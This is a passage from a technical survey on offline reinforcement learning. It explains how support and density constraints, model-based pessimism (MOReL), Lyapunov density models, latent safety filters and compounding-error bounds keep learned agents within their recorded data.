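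In continuous environments, the same state almost never recurs, so which actions count as recorded depends on a learned model, such as BCQ's generative model. Fujimoto and colleagues never saw BCQ fail with their chosen settings, but when they changed the settings slightly, its value estimates sometimes became unstable on HalfCheetah after 750,000 or more training steps. They suspected that the generative model was producing actions outside the data. On expert data, allowing larger adjustments to the generated actions also made performance worse and value estimates less stable.

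A small error rate per step adds up over a run. If the model lets through an unrecorded action on 0.1% of steps, a 500-step run has a 39% chance of containing at least one. The first such action may also lead to states where the model is less accurate, which is the subject of the compounding-error results in imitation learning.

### Concentrability and BEAR's bound

Offline reinforcement learning theorists usually measure how much more often a policy visits a state-action pair than that pair appears in the data, rather than whether the policy ever leaves the data. The smallest C that satisfies the visitation-ratio criterion is the policy's concentrability coefficient. Theorists often compute it separately for each step of the run and take the largest value.

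*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that if the coefficient C is finite for the best policy, a number of samples proportional to C is enough to get close to that policy. It adds that if C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the behavior policy's.

A support constraint limits actions, so the question is whether it also keeps C small. In their BEAR paper, Kumar and colleagues proved a bound for Π_ε, the set of policies that stay within the thresholded support:

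C(Π_ε) ≤ C(β) · (1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) · f(ε)))

The coefficient compares visits to states and gives a discounted average over the steps of a run. C(β) is the coefficient for the behavior policy, and it equals 1 when that policy alone produced the data. The important term is f(ε), the smallest share of the data found in any state that a policy in Π_ε can reach. A second theorem uses the product of C(Π_ε) and the average error in fitting the values to bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one.

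The bound can stay moderate over long runs. If the behavior policy moves around a loop of ten rooms and spends a tenth of its time in each, f(ε) is 0.1 regardless of the run's length. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and C(β) = 1, the bound is about 940. This is loose, because no policy can visit a room more than ten times as often as it appears in the data, but it is still usable.

The next example has twenty-one rooms in a row, joined by twenty doors. The behavior policy opens each door it reaches with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the run. At every door, the probability of opening it is twice the threshold of 0.05. But the behavior policy gets through all twenty doors only once in 10²⁰ runs, which makes f(ε) about 8 × 10⁻²³ and the bound about 10²⁴.

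This time the main problem is missing data, rather than the looseness of the bound. A policy that opens every door reaches the last room in every run, 10²⁰ times as often as the behavior policy. Even a log of a billion runs would probably contain nothing beyond the ninth or tenth door. The constraint permits each door because of the behavior policy's true probabilities, but nobody could estimate them in rooms that the log never reached.

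A run's length is therefore harmful when reaching a state takes many uncommon choices in a row. Raising ε excludes some of these routes, along with some good actions. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that restricting actions can be more conservative than restricting the distribution of states directly, especially when several policies produced the data. They left restricting the state distribution to later work. One response is to plan ahead so that the agent stays in familiar states.

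### Stitching

The office agent stitched the first half of one recorded run to the second half of another. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines stitching as combining segments of different trajectories into one that the dataset doesn't contain.

Much of offline reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation comes from stitching, which combines parts of different recorded runs. Suppose one run goes from a good start through a junction to a poor end, and another goes from a poor start through the same junction to a good end. An agent can join the good start to the good end, although neither run contains that full sequence. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), a paper on scheduling, argues that a dataset is much more likely to contain useful pieces of many runs than one complete optimal run. A criterion that rejected every new sequence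 would rule out these improvements.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) formally describes what happened in the office. It considers data from a mixture of policies, with no record of which policy produced which run. Cloning the combined data gives a single policy with the same visitation distribution as the mixture, but the states that tend to follow a given state can differ. In the paper's five-state example, no recorded run passes through state 2 and later reaches state 4, but the cloned policy does so with positive probability. Even infinite data from the same mixture would not include such a run.

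Stitching gives reliable predictions when the state records everything that affects what happens next, and when any cost or harm depends only on the current state, the action and its result. A recorded transition from the junction to the shelf is then good evidence about the next robot to reach the junction, wherever it came from. But suppose the state includes the robot's position and battery level but not its load. One run took 50 kg from the dock to the junction, and another took 5 kg from the junction across a weak bridge. The stitched run takes 50 kg across the bridge, and the log contains no evidence about whether the bridge will hold.

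In the office example, the remedy is to add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has read confidential material. This splits the menu into two states. When the flag is set, the outside email has probability zero in the log, so a check on actions alone rejects it, and the cloned agent would never send it.

However, someone has to know in advance which facts need a flag, and each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Ten such facts can split one menu into up to 1,024 versions, each with less data. Making the complete history part of the state would cover every fact in the log, and pair support would then be much the same as sequence support. But almost every state in a long run would be new. The same problem arises with language-model agents, whose state is often a history of text.

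Stitching can also take an agent outside the recorded states. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out that recorded runs in realistic environments almost never cross exactly, so an agent joins them only because its network treats similar states alike. They trained agents to move boxes between neighboring quarters of a grid, then tested them on moving boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. The starting and final positions were familiar, but an agent could carry one box to the last quarter while the others were still in the intermediate one, a layout that never occurred in training. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, although larger networks helped.

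### Why a threshold on sequence probability fails

Requiring sequence support, with a threshold ε as for actions, would reject the office agent's run, but it could also reject every ordinary run. Suppose a behavior policy chooses among ten equally common actions at each of fifty steps. Every run it produces is ordinary but has a probability of 0.1⁵⁰ = 10⁻⁵⁰, even before counting any randomness in the environment. A threshold above that value rejects all of these runs, and a threshold below it accepts them all. Requiring an exact match in the log would be no better, since a million recorded runs would contain practically none of the runs that the same policy produces next.

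The threshold would also have to change with length. If one of the fifty actions had a probability of one in a million, the whole run would have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁵. An ordinary run of sixty steps has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, so any threshold that rejects the odd fifty-step run also rejects the ordinary sixty-step run.

Averaging the log probability over the steps corrects for length but hides the odd action. The average is −2.30 nats for an ordinary run and −2.53 for the run with the odd action, about the same as for a run in which every action has a probability of 0.08.

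### Sequence ratios and visitation ratios

A density ratio avoids the absolute scale by dividing a run's probability under the new policy by its probability in the data. If a memoryless policy produced the data, the environment's probabilities cancel:

p_π(τ) / p_β(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_β(aₜ|sₜ)

An agent that acts exactly like the behavior policy has a ratio of 1 for every run. The product is correct only if π_β(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the data-collecting process assigned to the action given the full history. For the office agent's run, the frequencies at the menu give a product of (0.5/0.5) · (0.5/0.5) = 1, but the true ratio is 0.25 divided by zero because the data-collecting process never produces that run.

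The ratio also grows quickly when an agent departs from the data a little at every step. If each of its actions is 1.1 times as likely as in the data, the ratio is 117 after fifty steps. If each is twice as likely, the ratio is about 10¹⁵. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for any run length H and any C of at least 1, the largest visitation ratio can be C while the largest sequence ratio is C^H.

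Researchers first met this growth when estimating a new policy's return from old runs. Importance sampling makes this estimate by weighting each recorded run by its sequence ratio. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu et al., 2018) notes that the variance of these weights can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if the data split evenly between two actions at each step and the new policy splits 60–40, the variance is about 6 after 50 steps and 3 × 10⁸ after 500. When the variance is that large, a few recorded runs receive almost all the weight.

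Their solution was to use visitation ratios, which they illustrate with an agent moving around a circle of states. The behavior policy goes clockwise 90% of the time, and the new policy goes counterclockwise 90% of the time. Both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the visitation ratio for a counterclockwise step is 0.9/0.1 = 9, however long the agent has been moving. The sequence ratio for fifty such steps in a row is about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

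*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, the variance with sequence ratios is always exponential in the run length, and visitation ratios can reduce it to the order of the length squared. But visitation ratios don't always reduce the variance. In one of the paper's two-step examples, the variance was 0.32 with visitation ratios and 0.23 with sequence ratios, even though the visitation ratios were known exactly.

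Visitation ratios achieve this by discarding information about which steps occurred together. That is acceptable when the quantity of interest is a sum over steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a bound for a learner that sees only the total reward of each run. The learner's error in estimating a new policy's total is at most of the order of H^(3/2) · √(C/n), where n is the number of runs and C is the largest visitation ratio, with a further factor for the number of reward functions the learner considers. The number of runs needed therefore grows with H³, not exponentially.

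*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, however, shows that some problems remain unsolvable with any amount of data when the learner sees only which of two runs is better, even if rewards are sums over steps and the visitation ratio is small. The results probably differ because Jia and colleagues assume that a memoryless policy produced the runs, while the earlier paper allows any distribution over runs, including one like the office log.

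Suppose each action in the office log has a fixed cost of zero or more, and every recorded run has a total cost of 5. Reading the file might account for all or none of the cost of the runs that include it, and the same is true of sending the email. Doing both could therefore cost anything from 0 to 10, and more runs of the same two kinds would never narrow that range. A memoryless policy would have produced some runs with both actions, and their totals would show how much the two cost together.

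Harm that depends on a combination of steps is harder still. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study tasks in which a run succeeds only if every step does, and the log records only the final outcome. They prove that for a task of H steps, a learner can need on the order of 2^H runs to find a good policy, even in a deterministic environment with a visitation ratio of at most 2. Their bound is about 260,000 runs for 20 steps and 3 × 10¹⁴ for 50. If each step is an independent choice between two actions and only one sequence succeeds, almost every run in a random log fails, and the learner can't tell which step caused the failure. A log that marked each step as a success or failure would avoid the need for exponentially many runs.

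## How can an agent avoid actions that lead out of the data later?

A familiar action can lead to a state where every available action is unfamiliar. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent choosing between two actions, both common in its data. One lets the agent keep taking common actions indefinitely, while the other soon leads to states where every available action is rare. Both pass a threshold based on how common the current action is, and by the time an action fails it, the agent has no acceptable option left.

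To avoid actions that lead out of the data later, an agent has to consider what could happen after each action. It can do this during training, by learning from simulated trajectories that end badly when they leave the data, or while acting, by checking which futures each action leaves possible.

### MOReL: imagined runs that stop at the edge of the data

*MOReL* (model-based offline reinforcement learning; Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) learns a model that predicts the next state, then trains a policy on runs simulated with that model. Without a safeguard, training would favor policies that exploit the model's mistakes, so MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown.

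In the theory, a state-action pair is known if the predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to be within α of the true one in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Nobody can check this without knowing the environment, so the practical version trains four networks on the same data from different starting weights. If any two of their predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold, the pair counts as unknown. This "unknown state-action detector" is more permissive than a strict support constraint, because an action that never occurs in the data can still count as known if the networks have learned enough from similar actions to make similar predictions for it.

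In an imagined run, an unknown action leads to HALT, an added state that the agent can never leave and where each step gives a reward of −κ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ is 1 and γ is 0.99, HALT is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, the lowest possible return. The model's predictions beyond that point don't affect training, even if they would have included high rewards.

Kidambi and colleagues prove how far the pessimistic model's estimate Ĵ of a policy's return can be from the real return J. Let R_max be the largest possible reward, with κ set to the same value, and let T be the hitting time, the first step at which the policy takes an unknown action in the real environment. T is infinite if it never does. Leaving out a term for errors in the starting states, the bounds are

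Ĵ ≤ J + 2γR_max·α/(1 − γ)²

Ĵ ≥ J − 2γR_max·α/(1 − γ)² − 2R_max/(1 − γ) · E[γ^T]

The upper bound limits overestimation, but a tight bound requires a very small α. With the numbers above, even an α of 0.001 allows an error of about 20 on a scale from −100 to 100. The lower bound has an extra term because the model may badly undervalue a policy that enters unknown states and does well there.

The hitting-time term depends on how likely the policy is to enter unknown territory and how soon. If the policy always enters at step 100, E[γ^T] is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 and the term is 73. If it always enters at step 500, the term is 1.3. If it enters at step 10 in a tenth of its runs and never in the others, the term is 18.

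This weighting makes sense for estimating discounted returns, where late rewards hardly matter. It is less suitable for judging trajectories, because a policy that leaves the known region late in every run can have a much smaller term than one that leaves it early in a tenth of its runs. A trajectory criterion would more naturally use the undiscounted chance of ever leaving.

The same term, applied to the best possible policy, bounds how much return MOReL may lose. Kidambi and colleagues show that no offline algorithm can improve on this loss in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. But the bound depends on where the best policy would go, so bounding how often the learned policy leaves the data needs a separate proof. HALT also exists only in simulated runs, so nothing stops the finished agent if it takes an unknown action.

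When it appeared, MOReL had the best score on 12 of 20 combinations of simulated robots and datasets. The next best method, a version of BRAC, had the best score on 5. MOReL averaged 64.4 over 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 54.9 for CQL and 39.8 for BEAR. Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in a learned model without the detector or HALT. These policies often did as well as BCQ and BEAR at first, but on three of the four robots their performance could drop quickly after a few hundred training steps.

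In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the idea of cutting imagined runs short. They train a model that gives each possible next state an energy, low for plausible outcomes and high for implausible ones. If even the lowest energy found is above a threshold, the imagined run ends and contributes no further value. Ending the run is pessimistic only if continuing would have been worth more than zero. Within the familiar region, the method also lowers values on which an ensemble of models disagrees.

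The method's performance bound includes the undiscounted chance that the best policy ever enters the high-energy region, so entering it at step 500 counts as much as entering it at step 10. It averages 80.8 on D4RL's locomotion datasets, barely above the 80.0 of an earlier method, MOBILE. MOReL's 64.4 isn't directly comparable, because the two papers report different averages for CQL (61.6 in the newer one).

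### Lyapunov density models

Kang and colleagues propose a measure of familiarity that accounts for what can happen later. They start from Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to show that a system can stay near a resting point. Such a function gives each state an energy, and a controller can always choose an action that doesn't raise it. A Lyapunov density model (LDM) replaces energy with rarity in the data.

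Let P(s, a) be the density of a state-action pair in the data, and let f(s, a) be the next state in a deterministic environment. A continuous function G is an LDM if it satisfies two conditions for every pair:

1. At the next state there is an action a′ with G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
2. G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

Many functions can satisfy these conditions. The least restrictive one is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ, aₜ)

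The formula compares possible futures by the rarest pair the agent would meet in each, and selects the future where that pair has the highest data density. G is minus the log of that density.

For a threshold ε, the pairs with G ≤ −log ε form a level set of G. If the agent takes an action in this set, condition 1 guarantees that the next state has an action whose G is no higher, so that action is also in the set. The same argument applies at every later step. Condition 2 guarantees that every pair in the set has a density of at least ε. The agent can therefore stay inside the thresholded support forever by always choosing from the set. With the least restrictive G, the set is the largest with this property.

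To compute G, Kang and colleagues start with G(s, a) = −log P(s, a) and repeat the update

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′)}

This resembles the Bellman update but replaces its sum with a maximum. The result therefore depends only on the most unusual step, unlike an average of log probabilities, which depends on every step.

Suppose the warehouse robot moves between a hall, a ramp and a yard, and its operators usually switched the recorder off when it reached the yard. The table shows each pair's density in the log and the result of two updates, converted from G back into densities. In terms of densities, each update sets a pair's entry to the smaller of its density in the log and the highest current entry at the next state.

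| State and action | Density in the log | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, wait | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Hall, drive to the ramp | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Ramp, drive on to the yard | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ramp, return to the hall | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Yard, wait | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The first update lowers the value of "drive on to the yard" to 0.01, because waiting is the only recorded action in the yard. The second update affects the hall, where driving to the ramp now has a value of 0.04 because the best continuation is to turn round. Further updates don't change the values.

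With a threshold of 0.1, a check on each pair's own density lets the robot drive to the ramp and on to the yard, where it has no permitted action. At the same threshold, the LDM permits only waiting in the hall. With a threshold of 0.03, the LDM also permits driving to the ramp, provided the robot then comes back. It still excludes driving on to the yard, although the log contains that action almost nine times as often as driving back.

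The yard might be safe. Its density is low because of when the operators stopped recording, and an LDM cannot distinguish that from danger. Someone who knew that runs properly end in the yard would have to mark arrival there as acceptable.

### Why planning a few steps ahead may not help

A simpler remedy is to plan several steps ahead and require every planned step to meet the density threshold. Kang and colleagues show that this can fail for any planning length, even when the planner knows the environment and the data density exactly.

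Suppose a planner looks three steps ahead. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and earns more by moving right. The data contain moves left from 0, −1 and −2, staying at −3, and moves right from 0, 1 and 2, each with density 1/8. The remaining eighth of the data is spread thinly over many actions at position 3.

Three consecutive moves to the right each meet a threshold of 1/8, so the agent moves right. At position 1, the only recorded action is another move right, and the agent can no longer avoid position 3, where every action is rare. With an LDM, the agent instead moves left to −3, where it can stay indefinitely at a density of 1/8. Planning four steps ahead would solve this case but fail on a line one position longer.

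### The control experiments

Kang and colleagues tested LDMs on three simulated tasks. In one, the Hopper robot had to reach a target position, with 8.5 million recorded transitions as training data. In another, a lunar lander had to reach a landing pad, with 1.65 million transitions. In the third, SimGlucose, the agent had to keep a simulated patient's blood glucose near 140, with 100 to 180 as the safe range. Its training data was a million transitions from a standard insulin controller.

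In each task, a planner looked one step ahead with a learned dynamics model and picked an action from 1,024 random candidates, or 8,000 for the lander. Kang and colleagues compared four versions of the planner: one constrained by an LDM, one by the plain density model, one by disagreement among five dynamics models, and one with no constraint. They ran each version with five random seeds and used the best threshold for each constraint.

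The LDM had the highest median reward in all three tasks, while the unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. On Hopper, a loose threshold let the robot fall over, a moderate one let it hop to the target, and a strict one left it standing still, which kept it in the data but didn't accomplish the task.

Two details complicate the comparison between the LDM and the plain density constraint. Before training the LDM for Hopper and the lander, Kang and colleagues manually assigned a very low density to the points where a run had ended early. This gave the LDM direct information about failures that the plain density constraint doesn't appear to have had. The planner also looked only one step ahead, so the experiments didn't test whether an LDM outperforms a density check over a longer plan.

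The experiments also used the failure rate, such as how often Hopper fell, as a stand-in for how often the agent left the data. The data were concentrated in states without failures, so the two were likely to coincide. Kang and colleagues aim to keep a controller's learned parts reliable, and they describe satisfying physical safety constraints as a separate purpose. They also say that staying in the data doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) also say that data constraints don't imply safety, so their method has to assume that the behavior policy's runs stay in a safe set.

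### What happens when the LDM is only approximate

The guarantee assumes that G is exact. In practice, a neural network learns G from recorded transitions, and the search for the action with the lowest G can find an unfamiliar action whose G the network underestimates. This is extrapolation error again, with the sign reversed. Kang and colleagues counter it by using the penalty from CQL with its sign reversed too.

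Their analysis measures the effect of the remaining errors. Let δ be the average error in fitting an update, and let R be the "recoverability" of the system, the largest factor by which an agent can increase the density of its current pair by moving elsewhere. The analysis also puts a discount γ on the future term in the update. If the density model is exact and training has run long enough, an agent that starts with a learned G of at most −log ε has a future in which, at every step t,

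log P(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ · [log ε − Rδ/(ε(1 − γ))]

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and no fitting error, the guaranteed density is about 0.002 after 100 steps. After 500 steps it is 10⁻¹⁵², which is useless as a guarantee. Fitting error lowers the guaranteed density further, by a factor of 22,000 from the start if R is 10 and δ is only 0.001.

Without a discount, the guarantee doesn't weaken over time, but the proof requires the system to settle into states where G and −log P are nearly equal. The Hopper and lander experiments used no discount, and the SimGlucose experiments used a discount of 0.9. The corresponding analysis for a plain density check gives no guarantee beyond the last planned step.

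### Choosing among imagined runs

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies the worst-step idea to an agent that has already been trained. The agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it also predicts future states. In the paper's method, SAS (self-alignment for safety), the agent predicts several runs from the starting state. SAS compares the runs by their least familiar step and keeps the one where that step is most familiar. It uses a short segment of that run as a prompt for a second round of predicted runs, and takes the final prompt from that round. The final prompt steers the agent's behavior without changing its weights.

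On 12 Safety Gymnasium tasks, where simulated robots have to avoid hazards, SAS reduced the average cost of an agent trained with cost information from 1.18 to 0.895, with 1 as the limit. The agent's reward hardly changed. On PointGoal1, however, the cost rose from 1.12 to 1.27.

SAS didn't use the costs to choose prompts. Han and colleagues attribute its success to the expert demonstrations in the data, which concentrate in safe regions, so familiar states mostly have low costs. Results on robots without cost labels fit this explanation. With expert data, 20% of Humanoid runs failed without SAS and 10% failed with it. With medium-quality Hopper data, every run failed with or without SAS.

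### Steering back from unfamiliar states

An agent can't prevent every departure from the data by looking ahead, since a random slip or a push can take it out of the data even after a familiar action. Methods for out-of-distribution state correction train the agent to return to the data. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 conference paper by Jiang, Jiang and Tan, describes earlier versions. SDC, from 2022, makes the agent's next states match those the behavior policy would produce, which can be needlessly restrictive. OSR and SCAS use separately trained dynamics models to choose the way back, so they depend on the accuracy of those models.

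Jiang and colleagues' method, DASP (density-aware safety perception), adds random noise to recorded states to imitate an agent being knocked off course. It predicts the next state that the policy's action would lead to from each noisy state, then estimates that next state's density in the data. The policy receives a bonus for reaching denser states. The bonus is capped, so the agent only has to reach states that are familiar enough and isn't pulled toward the most common ones.

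DASP averaged 89.0 on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, against 86.2 for OSR. The more relevant test used outside forces to push the robots into unseen states. Under the strongest forces, DASP's score fell from 70.4 to 54.6 on HalfCheetah, from 108.6 to 89.5 on Hopper and from 108.6 to 89.1 on Walker2d. OSR started lower on Hopper and Walker2d but lost less, falling to 94.7 and 88.6, so DASP's higher scores don't show that it recovers better.

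DASP looks only one step ahead. In the warehouse example, it would allow the agent to drive to the ramp, because the ramp is a common state. At the ramp, it would favor returning to the hall over driving on to the yard, which is rarely recorded. This works because the agent can drive back from the ramp, but if the ramp were one-way, the correction would come too late.

Jiang and colleagues use "safe" to mean dense in the data. To check their score, they compared actions from a well-trained policy, which they labeled safe, with random actions, which they labeled unsafe. On HalfCheetah, the policy's actions scored 0.64 on average and the random actions 0.38. The score therefore separates familiar outcomes from unfamiliar ones, but the test had no independent measure of harm.

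### Filters that treat the unfamiliar as a failure

A safety filter sits between an agent and its environment. It lets an action through if the agent could still avoid failure afterward, and otherwise substitutes an action of its own. The usual method, called reachability analysis, gives each state z a margin ℓ(z) that is negative in failure states, and computes

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

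where z′ is the next state. V is the smallest margin that the system will meet even if it acts as safely as possible. The structure is the same as that of an LDM, with specified failures where the LDM has rare pairs.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) made this practical for robots that work from camera images. Its filter runs on a world model, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and predicts how they change. But a world model can be wrong about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car entering a danger zone absent from the training data. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe spot, so the filter detects no danger.

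The UNISafe filter treats predictions outside the training data as failures in their own right. An ensemble of networks predicts the next state, and the filter measures how much the networks disagree after subtracting the randomness that each one predicts. If the disagreement is above a threshold, the safety margin becomes negative, which marks a failure. The filter then uses reachability analysis to avoid actions that would lead to such a failure later.

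Seo and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction, which calibrates a cut-off on held-out data. For each held-out run, they find a level that all but a small share of its steps stay below. They then choose a threshold high enough for most runs. With a chosen probability, a new run from the same source will have at most that share of its steps above the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect unfamiliar ones.

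In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Most filters used a world model trained on 3,000 runs, some of them failures, and each filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter avoided | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Labeled failures | 30% | 68% | 1% |
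| Unfamiliar predictions, after training only on successful runs | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| Labeled failures and unfamiliar predictions (UNISafe) | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| The same, without subtracting expected randomness | 18% | 54% | 28% |

The filter trained only on successes is the closest to a pure support criterion. It prevented about as many failures as the filter with labeled failures, but the robot still failed in more than a quarter of runs. UNISafe, which combines the two, worked better than either alone, but it replaced 38% of the robot's actions, compared with 7% for the filter with labeled failures and 14% for the filter trained only on successes.

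Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, the game of pulling blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that guarded only against labeled failures.

A test with a simulated car shows why a measure of unfamiliarity should depend on the action as well as the state. All 1,000 runs in the data avoided the danger zone. Filters based on ensemble disagreement classified positions as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 94%, and those based on the density of state-action pairs reached 92%. Filters based on the density of states alone reached 77%, because the world model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking states.

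None of this is a guarantee for the whole system. UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances, and its world model can be wrong even about familiar situations. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023), which describes an earlier filter for camera-based navigation and driving, also gives no proof that the system will stay in the data.

### What each method needs

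All of these methods need a way to measure familiarity, and most also need a model of the environment.

| Method | Dynamics model | Measure of familiarity | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOReL | Ensemble of four | Agreement between predictions | Training |
| Fang and colleagues' method | Energy-based | Energy of the most plausible next state | Training |
| LDM | None to learn G, but the planner used one | Density model | While acting |
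| SAS | Part of the agent | Density estimated from imagined runs | While acting |
| DASP | One step ahead | Density of the predicted next state | Training |
| UNISafe | World model | Agreement between predictions | While acting |

The theory behind LDMs also relies on a Markov state, one that contains everything relevant to what happens next. The office agent's menu isn't such a state. All four state-action pairs in its log are equally common, so if sending the email ends the run, an LDM gives the recorded runs the same score as a run in which the agent reads the confidential file and then emails someone outside the company. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because no later step is rare.

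Kang and colleagues extend their analysis to agents that see only part of the state. The same algorithm still works, but with a weaker guarantee, which applies to the average next observation and has an extra error term for variation around that average. For the office agent, that variation is zero, so the extra term does not reveal the problem.

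## What do compounding-error results say about checking one step at a time?

Checking steps one at a time gives a pass rate, such as 99.9% of actions inside the support. The effect of the remaining failures on a whole run depends on what happens after them. If the agent soon returns to familiar states, a rare failure does little harm. But if the failure leads to states where the agent is less reliable, more failures follow, and the total error grows faster than the length of the run. This is called compounding error, and researchers have studied it mainly in imitation learning, where an agent learns to act like an expert from recorded runs, without seeing any rewards.

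### How a small error rate can cost εH²

Behavioral cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction of the expert's action from the state, and its training data contains only states that the expert reached. Once the cloned policy runs by itself, its own actions determine which states it reaches.

Ross and Bagnell worked out what this can cost in 2010. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Suppose each step has a reward between 0 and 1, the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the cloned policy takes a different one with probability ε. Until its first mistake, the agent is in a run that the expert could have produced, so the measured rate ε applies. Afterward it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it earns nothing more. The first mistake falls on step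 t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it puts the remaining H − t + 1 rewards at risk. The expected loss is therefore at most

Σ from t = 1 to H of (H − t + 1) · ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) ≤ ε · H(H + 1)/2

If ε is only an average over the steps, the mistakes may cluster at the start of the run, so the bound rises to εH². The table shows the sum for ε = 0.001.

| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one mistake | Average number of steps at or after the first mistake |
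|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 9,001 |

Lengthening a run from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the loss by 75. The loss then grows more slowly, because an agent can't lose more than the whole run. Reducing the average loss in a 1,000-step run to one step would require an error rate of about two in a million.

This is a worst case, since real agents often recover. Ross and Bagnell constructed a task where a policy with error rate ε loses reward on the order of εH². But as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, behavioral cloning would learn that task perfectly from a single expert run. The example shows how much reward a policy can lose at a given error rate, but not what its error rate will be after training.

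### Corrections on the agent's own states

DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and other researchers introduced in 2011, collects training data from the states the learner reaches. The learner runs its current policy, and an expert labels each state with the action they would have taken. The learner then trains on the new labels and repeats the process.

How much checking one step at a time helps depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines a recoverability parameter μ as the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterward. An agent's total loss is the sum of these single-action losses over the steps of its own runs. If it makes mistakes at a rate of ε in the states it visits, it makes εH of them on average in a run of H steps, so its average loss is at most μεH.

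Suppose a wrong turn delays the warehouse robot by five steps before it gets back on its route. With ε = 0.001 and H = 1,000, it loses at most five steps per run on average, compared with 368 if it never recovered. If a wrong action can tip the robot over, μ is as large as the rest of the run, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger can teach the agent to recover only from mistakes where recovery is possible.

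The ε in this bound also differs from the one in behavioral cloning, because it is the error rate on the agent's own states rather than the expert's. A low error rate on the expert's states doesn't guarantee a low one on the agent's.

### A limit that expert labels don't remove

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether the quadratic growth of loss with run length, H, comes from behavioral cloning or from the problem itself. They studied tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and a learner with N expert runs. For any learning algorithm, there is a task on which the expected loss is at least of the order of |S|H²/N. Behavioral cloning of a deterministic expert achieves this rate, so no algorithm improves on it in the worst case by more than a constant factor. If runs become ten times longer, the learner needs a hundred times as many expert runs to keep its total loss the same.

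The limit holds even if the learner can interact with the environment for N runs and query the expert in every state it visits. It will still miss some states, and in those it doesn't know what the expert would do or where any action leads. In the worst case, those states are also hard to recover from. DAgger's better bound doesn't contradict this, because it depends on μ being small.

Knowing the environment's dynamics helps. When the expert is deterministic and the dynamics are known, an algorithm by Rajaraman and colleagues has a loss that grows at most as H^(3/2) instead of H². It copies the expert in recorded states, and in other states it uses the dynamics to bring its state distribution close to the expert's.

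Their analysis of random experts relates more directly to support. They show that, for a learner that copies the frequencies of the recorded actions, the expected loss comes only from runs that visit a state missing from the expert's data. In that setting, checking each state against the expert's data would flag every run that contributes to the loss, although it could also flag runs that turn out well.

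### When longer runs cost nothing extra

Foster and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, behavioral cloning can avoid error that grows quadratically with the number of steps. They train the policy with log loss, the sum of −log π(a|s) over all the expert's actions, which is also used to train language models. Minimizing this loss finds the policy under which the complete recorded runs are most probable.

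If the policy class Π, the set of policies the learner can choose from, is finite and includes a deterministic expert, the loss is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of expert runs and R is the range of the total reward for a run. With a million policies, 10,000 expert runs, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, the bound is 0.014, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

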